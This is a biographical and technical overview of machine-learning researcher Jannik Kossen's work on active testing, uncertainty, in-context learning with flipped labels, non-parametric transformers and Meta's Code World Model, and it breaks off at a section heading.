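# Jannik Kossen: career and research on uncertainty and evaluation in machine learning

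## Who is Jannik Kossen, and where has he studied and worked?

Jannik Kossen is a machine-learning researcher who works on measuring the accuracy of models and the uncertainty of their answers. He trained as a physicist, then did his doctorate at the University of Oxford from 2020 to 2024 under Yarin Gal and Tom Rainforth. He then moved to Meta, where he has worked on language models that write code. At Oxford he led papers on testing models when correct answers are expensive to obtain, and on how language models use the examples in a prompt. He is also second author of a 2024 *Nature* paper on detecting made-up answers from language models.

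### Physics, a first paper and a popular book

Kossen's undated profile on the website of Rainforth's research group, *Jannik Kossen*, lists an MSc in Physics from Heidelberg University and periods of study in Bremen, Darmstadt, Padova and at University College London. He gives no degree for the last four and no years for any of the five, so their order is unclear. He also mentions practical experience at the engineering company Bosch, where he was a data science intern.

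ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning papers, has 17 entries on its page *Kossen, Jannik*. The earliest is "Structured Object-Aware Physics Prediction for Video Modeling and Planning", which appeared in 2020 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. The aim was to predict how a video continues by modelling the objects in it and the physics of their motion, and to use the predictions for planning. Kossen is the first of five authors, which in machine learning usually means he did the largest share of the work. The last is Kristian Kersting, professor of machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Kossen's time in Darmstadt probably explains the collaboration.

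Kersting also co-edited *Wie Maschinen lernen* ("How Machines Learn"; Kersting, Lampert and Rothkopf, 2019), a book that Kossen helped to write. Its 30 short chapters explain machine learning in German without formulas, using everyday situations in the life of a character named Lisa. Students with scholarships from the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, Germany's national scholarship foundation, wrote the book after forming a working group on the facts, opportunities and risks of AI. It grew out of two years of lectures and meetings, according to IST Austria's *Book release* (2019). Kossen co-wrote at least eight chapters, including the introduction and those on regression, outliers and decision trees.

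Apart from the book, Kossen describes himself as interested in AI's "societal and ethical implications" and reports having discussed AI ethics at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences, though he gives no date or title for the event. Neither his profiles nor the publicity for the book includes a statement of his own about how large AI's risks are. The warning about misuse in IST Austria's account comes from Christoph Lampert, one of the book's editors. The closest Kossen comes is in the abstract of the *Nature* paper, where he and three co-authors point to fabricated legal precedents and to a risk to human life in fields such as radiology.

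### The Oxford doctorate

Kossen belonged to two groups at Oxford. Gal's group, OATML (Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning), is in the Department of Computer Science. Rainforth's group, RainML, is part of OxCSML, the computational statistics and machine learning group in the Department of Statistics. OATML's *Jannik Kossen* lists both men as supervisors and gives the years as 2020 to 2024. The University of Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Jannik Kossen* gives Kossen's college as New College and his leaving date as 3 November 2024, but lists only Gal as supervisor. Neither page gives a thesis title.

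Kossen's colleagues in Gal's group included Sebastian Farquhar and Lorenz Kuhn. Farquhar was second author on the two papers Kossen led about active testing, a way to estimate a model's performance by labelling a few selected test points and correcting for how those points were chosen. Farquhar then led the *Nature* paper, with Kossen as second author and Kuhn as third. It uses semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Kuhn had already left the group when the paper came out in June 2024.

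Kossen also did two industry internships during his doctorate. As a research scientist intern at DeepMind, he studied how a model can decide which inputs are worth acquiring. As a student researcher at Google Research, he worked on models that connect images and text. He led a paper from each internship. The profiles give no dates for the internships, but ML Anthology lists the DeepMind paper at a 2022 workshop and the Google paper at a 2023 workshop.

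While at Oxford, Kossen also received reviewing awards from three conferences in 2021 and 2022, and gave talks in 2021 at Cohere, Google Research, AI Campus Berlin and a Stanford lecture course, according to OATML.

### Code World Model

At Meta, Kossen moved from studying whether to trust a model's answers to helping to build a model. Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) present Code World Model in *CWM*. It is a language model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Meta released in September 2025 for noncommercial research. They list Kossen as one of twelve core contributors, alongside three senior core contributors and 35 others. The core contributors after the first are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed, and the team does not describe each person's work.

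Language models usually learn code the way they learn any other text, by predicting what comes next. The team thought this was insufficient because a programmer also has to know what the code will do when it runs. So they ran a very large number of Python programs, recorded what happened after each line, and trained the model to predict those records, called traces.

In one of their examples, a short function takes two numbers, stores the first as `y`, and runs a loop in which a counter `i` rises from zero and the line `y += y * i` adds `y` times `i` to `y`. If the inputs are 1 and 3, both `y` and `i` equal 2 just before that line runs for the last time. The trace for this step lists the variables' current values, the line about to run, and the values afterwards, when `y` is 6. An ellipsis replaces any variable that has not changed. To predict the step correctly, the model has to get the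 arithmetic right and identify which line Python will reach next.

The team collected traces from more than 120 million functions and from the automated tests of more than 21,000 snapshots of real software projects. They also recorded about three million attempts by an AI agent to fix both real bugs and bugs the team had planted in such projects. They kept the failed attempts because those teach the model how a computer responds to commands and edits just as well as successful ones do.

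The best evidence on whether any of this helped is an ablation, an experiment in which researchers leave out parts of a system to see what each contributes. The team trained four smaller models, with 8 billion parameters each, that differed only in the data for the last seventh of their initial training, and gave them two kinds of test. In CruxEval, a model must predict the output of a short Python function from its input, or find an input that would produce a given output. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub, and a solution counts if it passes the project's tests. The scores are percentages.

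| Extra training data | CruxEval, output | CruxEval, input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Code changes, traces and agent records | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Traces raised output prediction by 29 points but did not change the repair of real software. Predicting what code will output is evidently a different skill from fixing it, at least in a model of this size. The agent records improved repair by 3.7 points. But the team added the datasets cumulatively, so no model had agent records without traces, and the traces may have contributed to that gain. The team also did not use reinforcement learning on these small models, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Traces may still help there.

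The full model solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem. It solved 65.8% when it wrote 16 candidate fixes for each problem, along with its own tests, and submitted the candidate that did best on the tests. Submitting the most common candidate instead gave 58.4%. With other research groups' software for running the agent, single-attempt scores fell to between 36.0% and 42.6%.

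Those were strong results for an open model of that size in 2025. But in February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, "SWE-bench Verified", September 2026). The ablation holds up better because it compares models that differ in one known respect.

Meta also checked the model for dangerous capabilities before release. Copet and colleagues report that, compared with three capable open models, it was unlikely to add meaningfully to cybersecurity, chemical or biological risks. In a preliminary test of its tendency towards undesirable behaviour, it performed about as well as most open models, though gpt-oss-120B did substantially better.

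### The neural debugger

Kossen is third of the four authors on *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes language models trained to imitate a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at a chosen line and lets programmers inspect the variables, skip over a function or go inside it. Programmers rarely look for a mistake by following a trace, which runs from the first line of a program to the last. The lead author, Maximilian Beck, did the work as an intern at Meta.

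The model receives the code, the current values of the variables and a command, and it predicts the state of the program after that command. "Step into" moves to the next line that runs, even if that line is inside another function. "Step over" treats a function call as a single step. A "breakpoint" jumps ahead to a particular line, however many lines run in between. To produce training data, the team arranged existing traces into trees that show which function called which, and then used random commands to move through the trees.

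They also trained the models to run programs backwards, from a result to an input that could have produced it. Often more than one input is right. For example, two numbers that add up to 10 might be 4 and 6 or 3 and 7. On CruxEval, the authors therefore accepted any input that gives the correct output when the function runs.

They built their larger model by training Code World Model further on debugger data. It predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main forward commands. On CruxEval, it predicted the output in a single jump in 77.9% of cases, compared with 58.1% for the original Code World Model when it had to answer in one step. Telling the larger model which line returns the result raised its score to 83.2%. It scored 66.5% on inputs. A much smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters and trained from scratch, scored 57.7% on outputs and 53.6% on inputs.

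I would not read the 83.2% as an advance in raw accuracy, because the original model had already reached 94.3% on outputs when it could reason in words first. The debugger's appeal is that it can jump, whereas the original model's reasoning took an average of 1,164 tokens (word fragments) per answer.

But accuracy fell as the models jumped over more of the program, and it fell faster for the small model. Most errors were in the values of variables, while the models usually predicted correctly which line came next. Beck and colleagues suggest studying whether a model's own uncertainty could be used to decide when a jump is safe, which would return to the subject of Kossen's doctorate. They tested the models only on Python and have not yet shown that a neural debugger helps anyone fix a bug, leaving program repair to future work.

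This paper, from March 2026, is the latest dated evidence of where Kossen works, and lists him on the CodeGen team at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Neither Meta paper gives his job title or start date, but he presumably joined between leaving Oxford in late 2024 and the release of Code World Model in September 2025. His profile on the Rainforth group's website is out of date and still calls him a PhD student. He has continued to publish with his Oxford colleagues. ML Anthology lists two joint conference papers from 2025, one on the meaning of uncertainty and one on active testing for large language models.

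### Three terms

Three terms recur throughout this research. If a model examines a chest X-ray and gives pneumonia a probability of 80% and no pneumonia 20%, the probabilities it assigns to these possible answers are its *predictive distribution*. The *label* is the correct answer for the X-ray, which a radiologist may have to be paid to supply. The *loss* measures how wrong the prediction was on that X-ray. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, or −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the X-ray and *y* its label. If the patient has pneumonia, the loss is −log 0.8, about 0.22; if not, it is −log 0.2, about 1.61. If the model had given the wrong answer a probability of 99%, the loss would be about 4.6, so confident mistakes result in a much higher loss. The predictive distribution is available as soon as the model has run, but the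 loss can't be calculated until the label is known.

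## How can a model be tested when labels are expensive?

The usual way to test a model is to average its losses over a set of examples, which requires a label for every example. A hospital might have thousands of X-rays but only enough money for a radiologist to label fifty. If it chose the fifty at random, their average loss would be an unbiased estimate, meaning that it would be right on average over many such samples. But the hospital draws only one sample. When a few bad mistakes account for most of the total loss, that sample may contain none of them or too many, and most of the money is spent labeling X-rays that the model gets right.

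In *Active Testing* (2021), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues proposed choosing more carefully which test points to label. Researchers already had many methods, known as active learning, for choosing which training data to label, but had largely ignored the cost of labelling test data. Kossen and Farquhar contributed equally to the paper.

### Choosing points without biasing the result

Suppose the hospital labels the X-rays that look hardest and averages the losses. The result will be too high, because the sample has too many hard cases. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, had already worked out a correction, mainly with training in mind. The tester draws points at random, but with higher probabilities for some than for others, and then gives less weight to the points that were more likely to come up. With *N* points in total and *M* labels, the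 estimate is

(1/*M*) × Σ *v*ₘ*L*ₘ

where *L*ₘ is the loss on the *m*th point drawn. Its weight is

*v*ₘ = 1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ) − 1]

where *q*ₘ is the probability, at that draw, of picking that point from those left. The name is LURE, for "levelled unbiased risk estimator". "Levelled" means that early draws don't count more than late ones, as they did in a simpler version. If all the remaining points are equally likely, the last bracket is zero, every weight is 1, and the formula gives an ordinary average.

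With a single label, the weight simplifies to 1/(*Nq*), which removes the bias. A point with loss *L* is drawn with probability *q* and then gives an estimate of *L*/(*Nq*). Multiplying the two gives *L*/*N*, and adding these up over all the points gives the true mean. This works as long as every point has some chance of being drawn, since a point with no chance would drop out of the sum.

Because the correction works for any such probabilities, the tester can pick the ones that make the estimate most precise. Ideally, they are proportional to the losses. Take three points with losses 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, so that the true mean is 0.4. One label chosen uniformly gives an estimate of 0.1 or 1.0. Drawing in proportion to loss gives this:

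| Loss | Probability *q* | Weight 1/(3*q*) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/12 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1/12 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 10/12 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Every draw gives exactly 0.4. Without the weights, the same draws would average 0.85, more than double the true value.

In practice, nobody knows the losses before labelling. The label may also be unpredictable, for instance when radiologists disagree about an X-ray. So the best a tester can aim for is to draw points in proportion to their *expected* loss, averaged over the labels they might have.

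### Guessing the losses

To estimate the expected loss, Kossen and colleagues use a second model, the surrogate, which assigns its own probabilities to the possible labels. They calculate the tested model's loss for each label, multiply it by the surrogate's probability for that label, and add up the results. Suppose the tested model gives an X-ray a 99% probability of showing pneumonia and the surrogate gives it 60%. The loss would be 0.01 with pneumonia and 4.6 without, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 4.6, or about 1.85. That makes the X-ray a strong candidate for labelling. If the tested model acted as its own surrogate, the expected loss would be about 0.06. The surrogate has to differ from the tested model because a model can't find its own confident mistakes this way.

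However, a bad surrogate can make estimates less accurate. Suppose it gives expected losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 in the three-point example. The tester then draws the third point only one time in nine. The estimate is 3.0 when the third point is drawn and 0.075 otherwise. It still averages 0.4, but a single estimate is likely to be worse than one from uniform sampling. To limit this risk, Kossen and his co-authors give every point a minimum probability of being drawn.

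Kossen and his colleagues compared active testing with random labelling on image classifiers trained on 50,000 images. Their surrogates were ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. To reach the same precision as random labelling, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten categories) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories).

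The choice of surrogate mattered a lot for a classifier trained on only 250 Fashion-MNIST images. Using the classifier as its own surrogate was worse than labelling randomly chosen test images. The best surrogate was a random forest, a quite different kind of model that combines many decision trees and needs less computation.

### Letting the surrogate make the estimate

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) uses a surrogate model to predict the loss on every point, then averages those predictions. The labels train the surrogate but don't enter the estimate directly.

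This has several advantages over LURE. When the surrogate improves, the estimate improves for every point, whereas LURE cannot revise the weights from its early draws. A single mislabelled point is also less likely to distort the estimate. And since the method needs no sampling probabilities, the tester can always choose the most useful point to label.

The authors' rule for finding that point is called XWING in an early abstract and XWED, for "expected weighted disagreement", in the full paper. It requires several versions of the surrogate. If version *k* gives label *y* a probability π*ₖ*(*y*), and π(*y*) is the average over the versions, the score is

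Σ *L*(*y*) × [average of π*ₖ*(*y*) log π*ₖ*(*y*) − π(*y*) log π(*y*)]

where the sum runs over the possible labels and *L*(*y*) is the tested model's loss if *y* is correct. When all versions give pneumonia a 50% chance, they are uncertain but agree, and the score is zero. When half of them are sure of pneumonia and half are sure of the opposite, a label would teach the surrogate something. The score is then high if the tested model's loss could be large.

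One experiment used a handwritten-digit classifier trained without sevens and a test pool of 60,000 digits that included them. The XWING rule selected mostly sevens at first, then other digits. The expected-loss rule, which works best for LURE, kept selecting sevens almost exclusively, so the surrogate stopped improving on the other digits. The new method had a lower error than both LURE and random labelling.

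A second experiment used the same three image datasets as in 2021, but with the surrogate trained only on the training data. Its estimate used no test labels and was still more accurate than LURE's with up to 50. This relied on the test images resembling the training images. On the digits with the missing sevens, both methods did badly if the surrogate was not updated.

With this method, the surrogate's errors carry over directly into the estimate. If a surrogate predicts losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 1.0 for the three points above, the estimate is always 0.5, which is off by 0.1. Further labels help only if they improve the surrogate. LURE, by contrast, is right on average whatever the surrogate, but can be far off in a single run.

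In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, including Rainforth (2026), found a way to use predicted losses without the bias. From each measured loss, they subtract the difference between the predicted loss on that point and the average predicted loss. With the predictions above, the first loss becomes 0.1 − (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.3, and the other two become 0.4 and 0.5. The mean is still 0.4, but an estimate from one uniformly chosen label is now off by at most 0.1. They then apply LURE to the adjusted losses. The method beat the existing ones on image classification and on predicting numbers from tables of data, though bad predictions can increase the scatter if the correction is too strong.

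### Language models

Retraining a surrogate after each new label is practical when testing a small image classifier, but takes too much computation for a large language model. Gabrielle Berrada, Kossen (second author) and colleagues removed most of that computation in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025).

Their surrogate is an existing language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt. This in-context learning does not change the model's weights. The surrogate stays fixed during the test and can be much smaller than the tested model. The tester can also choose points without the tested model's predictions, by favouring inputs on which the surrogate's probabilities are spread over several answers. The tester then runs the tested model only on the selected points.

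The team returned to LURE for the estimate because a crude, fixed surrogate affects LURE only by influencing which points are chosen. Using the surrogate's predictions as the estimate instead mostly gave much worse results.

The experiments tested the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Four of the tasks involved classifying short texts, with film reviews and financial news classified by sentiment, and sentences by whether they were subjective or contained hate speech. When Llama models were used as both surrogates and tested models, with up to 400 labels, the median reduction in error across these tasks was 32% compared with random labelling. Reductions were typically between 25% and 50%, and sometimes reached 80%. The 7-billion-parameter model worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter model.

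These gains are smaller than those for images. They are reductions in squared error, which for a random sample is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 32% reduction means active testing needs about a third fewer labels to reach the same error. On the fifth task, the harder multiple-choice questions of MMLU, active testing usually beat random labelling, but not in the hardest setting, the 70-billion-parameter model with examples in its prompt.

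The one clear failure on the film reviews came when the 70-billion-parameter model served as its own surrogate. The team looked at the 136 reviews with the highest losses and found that 67% had the wrong label. Removing all 136 fixed the problem. As in the three-point example with the bad surrogate, a point that looks easy is unlikely to be drawn, so if it is drawn and has a large loss, that loss gets a huge weight. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate had worked well on the same data, so a more capable surrogate isn't always better.

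A tester who runs active testing once also needs to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues use the bootstrap, which resamples the run's weighted losses many times with replacement and measures how much their average varies. Their nominal 95% intervals for the squared error contained its true value 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time for most runs with at least 100 labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee here, because each draw depends on earlier ones. The intervals were least accurate below 100 labels, where a tester with little money would need them most. Resampling also cannot reveal a rare, very large loss that the run has not yet drawn.

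### Comparisons with other methods

Those tasks all have a short, fixed list of answers, but people mostly use language models to write free text. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues adapted LURE to written answers in two ways, but neither beat random labelling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model.

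They instead sort the questions into five groups by the surrogate's semantic entropy over ten answers to each question. They give more labels to groups that are large or have mixed answers, choose questions at random within each group, and weight each group's average by its size. All questions in a group have the same weight, so no single unexpected result can dominate the estimate. This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random selection. For GPT-5.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels chosen this way were as good as 30 chosen at random.

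Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues had more success with LURE in *Generative Active Testing* (2026). They turned each multiple-choice question, drawn from medicine and science, into a true-or-false statement about the tested model's second choice, so that every question had the same two possible labels. Their best rule for choosing questions reduced the error by about 40% compared with random labelling. But only two of the nine rules they tried beat random labelling overall, and relying on the model's own entropy nearly doubled the error. Someone who has to pick a rule in advance would therefore probably see a smaller improvement than 40%. On this evidence, grouping the questions is the safer choice for language models.

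Other methods save money by using the stored answers of earlier models. For example, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares ways of choosing a few questions and predicting the full benchmark score from them. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) extends prediction to cases where earlier models answered different questions. These methods suit established benchmarks, where labels exist and the main cost is running the models, but they don't help with a task that no model has attempted.

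Random sampling is also hard to improve on without such records. In *CoT-Core* (2026), a random 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gave an average error of 0.0287. Two methods that select varied questions gave errors of 0.0279 and 0.0265.

### Paying for inputs

Kossen's internship at DeepMind dealt with a related problem, in which the inputs, rather than the labels, cost money. A doctor, for example, has to decide which tests to order and when, and each result may change which test is worth ordering next. In *Active Acquisition for Multimodal Temporal Data* (2022), Kossen and seven co-authors trained agents to decide at each moment which kinds of input to buy, such as sound or images. At the end, a model makes a prediction from the inputs the agent bought. The agent's reward decreases as the model's loss or the amount spent increases.

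The agents did fairly well on an artificial task with two rows of numbers. One row repeatedly counts down to zero, and the correct answer is the sum of the digits in the other row whenever the counter is at zero. An ideal agent would acquire 37% of the digits and 39% of the counter values. The trained agent acquired 46% and 69%, and the predictions were right 92% of the time. When images or speech replaced the numbers, the agents failed to generalise beyond their training data.

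Kossen and his coauthors also used two large collections of real video clips, AudioSet and Kinetics. As the penalty for acquiring sound rose on AudioSet, the agent went from acquiring 98% of it to acquiring 4%, or one segment out of 25. But it chose nearly the same moments in every clip, whatever the clip contained. A fixed schedule of equally spaced acquisitions did as well or better at the same total penalty. On Kinetics the agents beat such schedules, but only by finding a better fixed pattern, in which they never acquired sound and images at the same moment.

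An extra reward for each improvement in the prediction made the agents' choices vary between clips, but fixed schedules could still match the agents' performance on AudioSet. The paper suggests that the clips may be too uniform for timing to matter. The prediction model's uncertainty was also almost unrelated to its loss, so an agent had no reliable sign of when it had seen enough.

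## How do models use the examples and prior training they are given?

A language model can often do a task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. By 2022, researchers disagreed about how this in-context learning works. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues likened it to Bayesian inference, a general method for updating beliefs based on evidence. Sewon Min and colleagues found that performance barely fell when the examples had random labels. They argued that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt, and that the examples only convey the format, the kind of input and the possible answers.

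Kossen, the first author, and his supervisors Gal and Rainforth tested both views in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), which appeared at ICLR in 2024. They reasoned that an ideal learner should use the labels, follow them even against its prior training if there are enough of them, and give every example equal weight. From this they derived three hypotheses that experiments could refute.

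They used ten models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and nine classification tasks. Five tasks used single texts, such as film reviews or news stories, and four used pairs, such as two medical questions that might mean the same thing. A language model predicts the next token at every position in its prompt, so one run over a prompt with 140 examples gives a prediction for each label, based only on the examples before it. This gave the team whole learning curves without extra computation.

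### Random labels and private messages

The first hypothesis was Min's claim that predictions do not depend on which labels go with which inputs. To test it, Kossen and his co-authors replaced every label in the prompt with a random one. The average loss of Llama-2-70B rose on all nine tasks, by between 0.04 (recognising paraphrases) and 0.80 (sorting news by topic). Random labels also almost always hurt the other models' performance significantly on tasks where the model could beat guessing.

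Accuracy can hide the damage done by random labels. If the probability of the correct label falls from 95% to 60%, the model still gets the answer right, but its loss rises from 0.05 to 0.51. Llama-2-70B's loss rose when the team randomised only a fifth of the labels on film reviews, while its accuracy stayed fairly steady until about 60% of them were random. Min and colleagues had measured only accuracy. They had also used 16 examples throughout and only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, although the damage grows with both the number of examples and the size of the model.

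Random labels might merely confuse a model that is recognising a familiar task, so the team made a task that no model could have seen in training. The models had to identify who wrote each of 109 Slack messages that two team members had sent each other. Always naming the more frequent writer would be right 53% of the time. Every model except the smaller instruction-tuned Falcon did better than guessing, and the larger Llama 2 models did better than the smaller ones. This is the most direct evidence against Min's claim, because the link between writing style and name appeared only in the prompt.

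### Flipped labels

The second hypothesis was that examples can overcome a preference from pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Here is a short prompt with the usual labels swapped:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | negative |
| Dull from start to finish | positive |
| The cast is wonderful | ? |

Someone who follows the examples should answer "negative". But the model has learned from its training text that "wonderful" goes with "positive", and with only two examples it will probably answer "positive". With more examples it moves towards "negative", but its probability for that answer may stop at 75%, whereas with normal labels it would have reached 95% for "positive". Resistance to flipped labels means that the model gives the right answer with less confidence than it would have with normal labels.

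Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the possible labels, and is zero when the model is certain. A drop in confidence from 95% to 75% raises it by 0.36, close to the increase of 0.39 that Kossen and colleagues measured for Falcon-40B on film reviews. The table gives their results for two Llama 2 models with as many examples as the prompt could hold. On tasks with more than two labels, they replaced each label with the next one in the list.

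| Task | Accuracy lost, 7B (points) | Accuracy lost, 70B (points) | Entropy added, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 34 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Subjectivity | −3 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Hate speech | 26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Financial news | 15 | 13 | 0.40 |
| News topics | 47 | 51 | 1.00 |

On the first three tasks, which have two labels, the larger model was almost as accurate with flipped labels as with normal ones, so the evidence against the hypothesis comes from the model's confidence in its predictions. On the last two tasks, the model also made many more mistakes with flipped labels. Because the curves had flattened out, the authors rejected the hypothesis and thought more examples were unlikely to close the gap.

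Instructions didn't close the gap either. Telling the model that "negative means positive and positive means negative" helped when there were few examples, but the advantage disappeared as the prompt grew. Two other tests support the explanation that pre-training is responsible. When the labels were the neutral A and B, models learned both assignments equally well, and they learned them more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones. On the Slack messages, where a model should have little bias toward either writer, flipping the names made much less difference.

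### Labels that change partway through

The third hypothesis was that models give all the examples equal weight. The team built prompts with equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, in three orders: normal first, flipped first, or alternating. If the hypothesis were true, predictions would be the same for all three orders. But on almost every combination of model and task, the models favoured whichever rule came second. For Llama-2-70B on hate speech, the difference became clear only when the switch came after 30 examples.

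Kossen and his co-authors concluded that prompt instructions meant to control a model's behaviour may fail to override what it learned in pre-training, and that a user's later input may easily override the instructions.

### Does the limit still hold?

The second result no longer holds as a general claim about in-context learning. The prompts of the 2023 models could hold only 13 to 140 examples, depending on the model and task, so the claim that more would not help was an extrapolation. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose prompt can hold hundreds or thousands of examples. They used the same collection of financial news and also rotated the labels. As they added examples, performance with the rotated labels approached that with the original labels, and they concluded that many examples can override biases from pre-training.

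Flipped labels are still harder to learn. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also used financial news and found that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the task was to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly, while training the model's weights on the examples worked much better.

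Small models with few examples have the most trouble learning flipped labels. Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and found that none learned to classify by the flipped meanings. This result is more extreme than Kossen's, in which Llama-2-7B learned flipped subjectivity labels as well as normal ones from 79 examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also reports that models with just over a billion parameters improved on flipped labels as they saw more examples, though a model can improve without mastering the new rule.

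A model's size affects how it uses examples, as Jerry Wei and colleagues had argued in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They found that large models could override their prior knowledge and that small ones hardly changed their predictions. Kossen and his co-authors disputed both findings, partly because they set a different standard. Wei's team tested whether examples with flipped labels pushed accuracy on the original labels below chance, while Kossen's tested whether the model ended up performing as well and as confidently as it did with normal labels. On film reviews, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 passed the first test but failed the second.

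Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation based on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the prompt to another. They studied mainly three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. About twenty heads in the middle layers attach the class of each example sentence to the label that follows it. In the upper layers, about ninety others compare the new sentence's class with the stored ones and copy out the labels that match. When the labels are ordinary words, their usual meaning also affects the answer through parts of the model outside this circuit, and competes with the circuit's influence. In one family of models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, another group of heads suppressed the words' usual meaning more strongly as the models' preference for the flipped labels rose.

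*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training a model to follow instructions weakens its ability to follow flipped labels, and that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restores it. Kossen's results are consistent with the first finding, as flipping the labels on a hate speech task lowered accuracy by 20 points for Falcon-40B and by 53 points for its instruction-tuned version.

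Evidence on frontier models mostly concerns arbitrary labels, which are easier to learn because they don't conflict with the model's prior training. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), all four frontier models tested learned such labels for images. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 88% to 12% when it was given a few examples with the standard labels, so examples can also make a model worse at a task it already does well.

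### Learning from a whole dataset at once

Two years before the work on prompts, Kossen, Neil Band and colleagues introduced the non-parametric transformer in *Self-Attention Between Datapoints* (2021), to which Kossen and Band contributed equally. An ordinary neural network uses its training data to set its parameters, then makes a prediction from those parameters and a single input. The non-parametric transformer takes the whole dataset as input, including the training data at prediction time, so its predictions draw directly on other examples.

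The dataset is a table whose rows are data points and whose columns are attributes, including the label. The model turns every entry into a list of numbers and then alternates between two operations. In attention between data points, each row computes a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. Row *i* gives row *j* a weight proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*h*), where *h* is the dimension of the vectors, and takes the weighted average of the value vectors. Attention between attributes works the same way among the entries within a single row. Shuffling the rows changes the order of the predictions but not their values, so unlike language models, the model cannot give recent examples more weight.

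The team trained the model to fill in randomly hidden entries, both attributes and labels. Many training labels stayed visible, so the model could learn to use other rows' labels. The labels of test rows were always hidden.

To check that the model could do this, the team gave it protein data with the labels hidden, along with a copy of every row in which the label was visible. The model learned to find the matching row and copy its label. Its typical error was 0.44, compared with 3.62 for an ordinary network. When the team changed a visible label, the prediction changed with it. They then made the task harder by scrambling three columns and adding a constant to every copied label. The model's error was still only 0.75. The nearest-neighbour method, which averages the labels of the most similar rows, had an error of 5.64, little better than guessing, because it can copy a label but cannot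 learn to subtract the constant.

Language models are less reliable at such lookups. When Kossen and colleagues later included the test sentence itself among ten labelled examples, the models still made mistakes. They reached perfect accuracy only when the test sentence appeared four times.

On ten standard tabular datasets, the non-parametric transformer was competitive with boosted decision trees, the usual choice for such data. The table gives each method's average rank, where 1 is best.

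| Type of task | Non-parametric transformer | CatBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes (4 datasets) | 2.50 | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| Several classes (2) | 2.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Predicting a number (4) | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3.25 |

With so few datasets, these differences are too small to show which method is best. The model's reliance on other rows also varied by dataset. Scrambling all the other rows raised its error by 21% on the protein data but made no difference on a breast cancer dataset, where it had evidently learned to treat each row separately.

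The main drawback is the memory and time required. Attention compares every row with every other, so doubling the rows quadruples the memory. At about 8,000 rows, a standard version filled a 24-gigabyte graphics card, and the team had to split larger datasets into random batches. Training on the 45,730 rows of protein data took nearly twelve hours, while CatBoost needed about nine minutes, including the search for good settings.

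Like the non-parametric transformer, TabPFN, a later model for tabular data, takes labelled rows as input along with the rows to be predicted, and its second version also alternates attention across rows and columns. But the non-parametric transformer needs fresh training for each dataset, while TabPFN's developers trained it once, on millions of artificial datasets, and it can then make predictions for a new table without further training. This makes it closer to a language model learning from its prompt.

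### Three Towers

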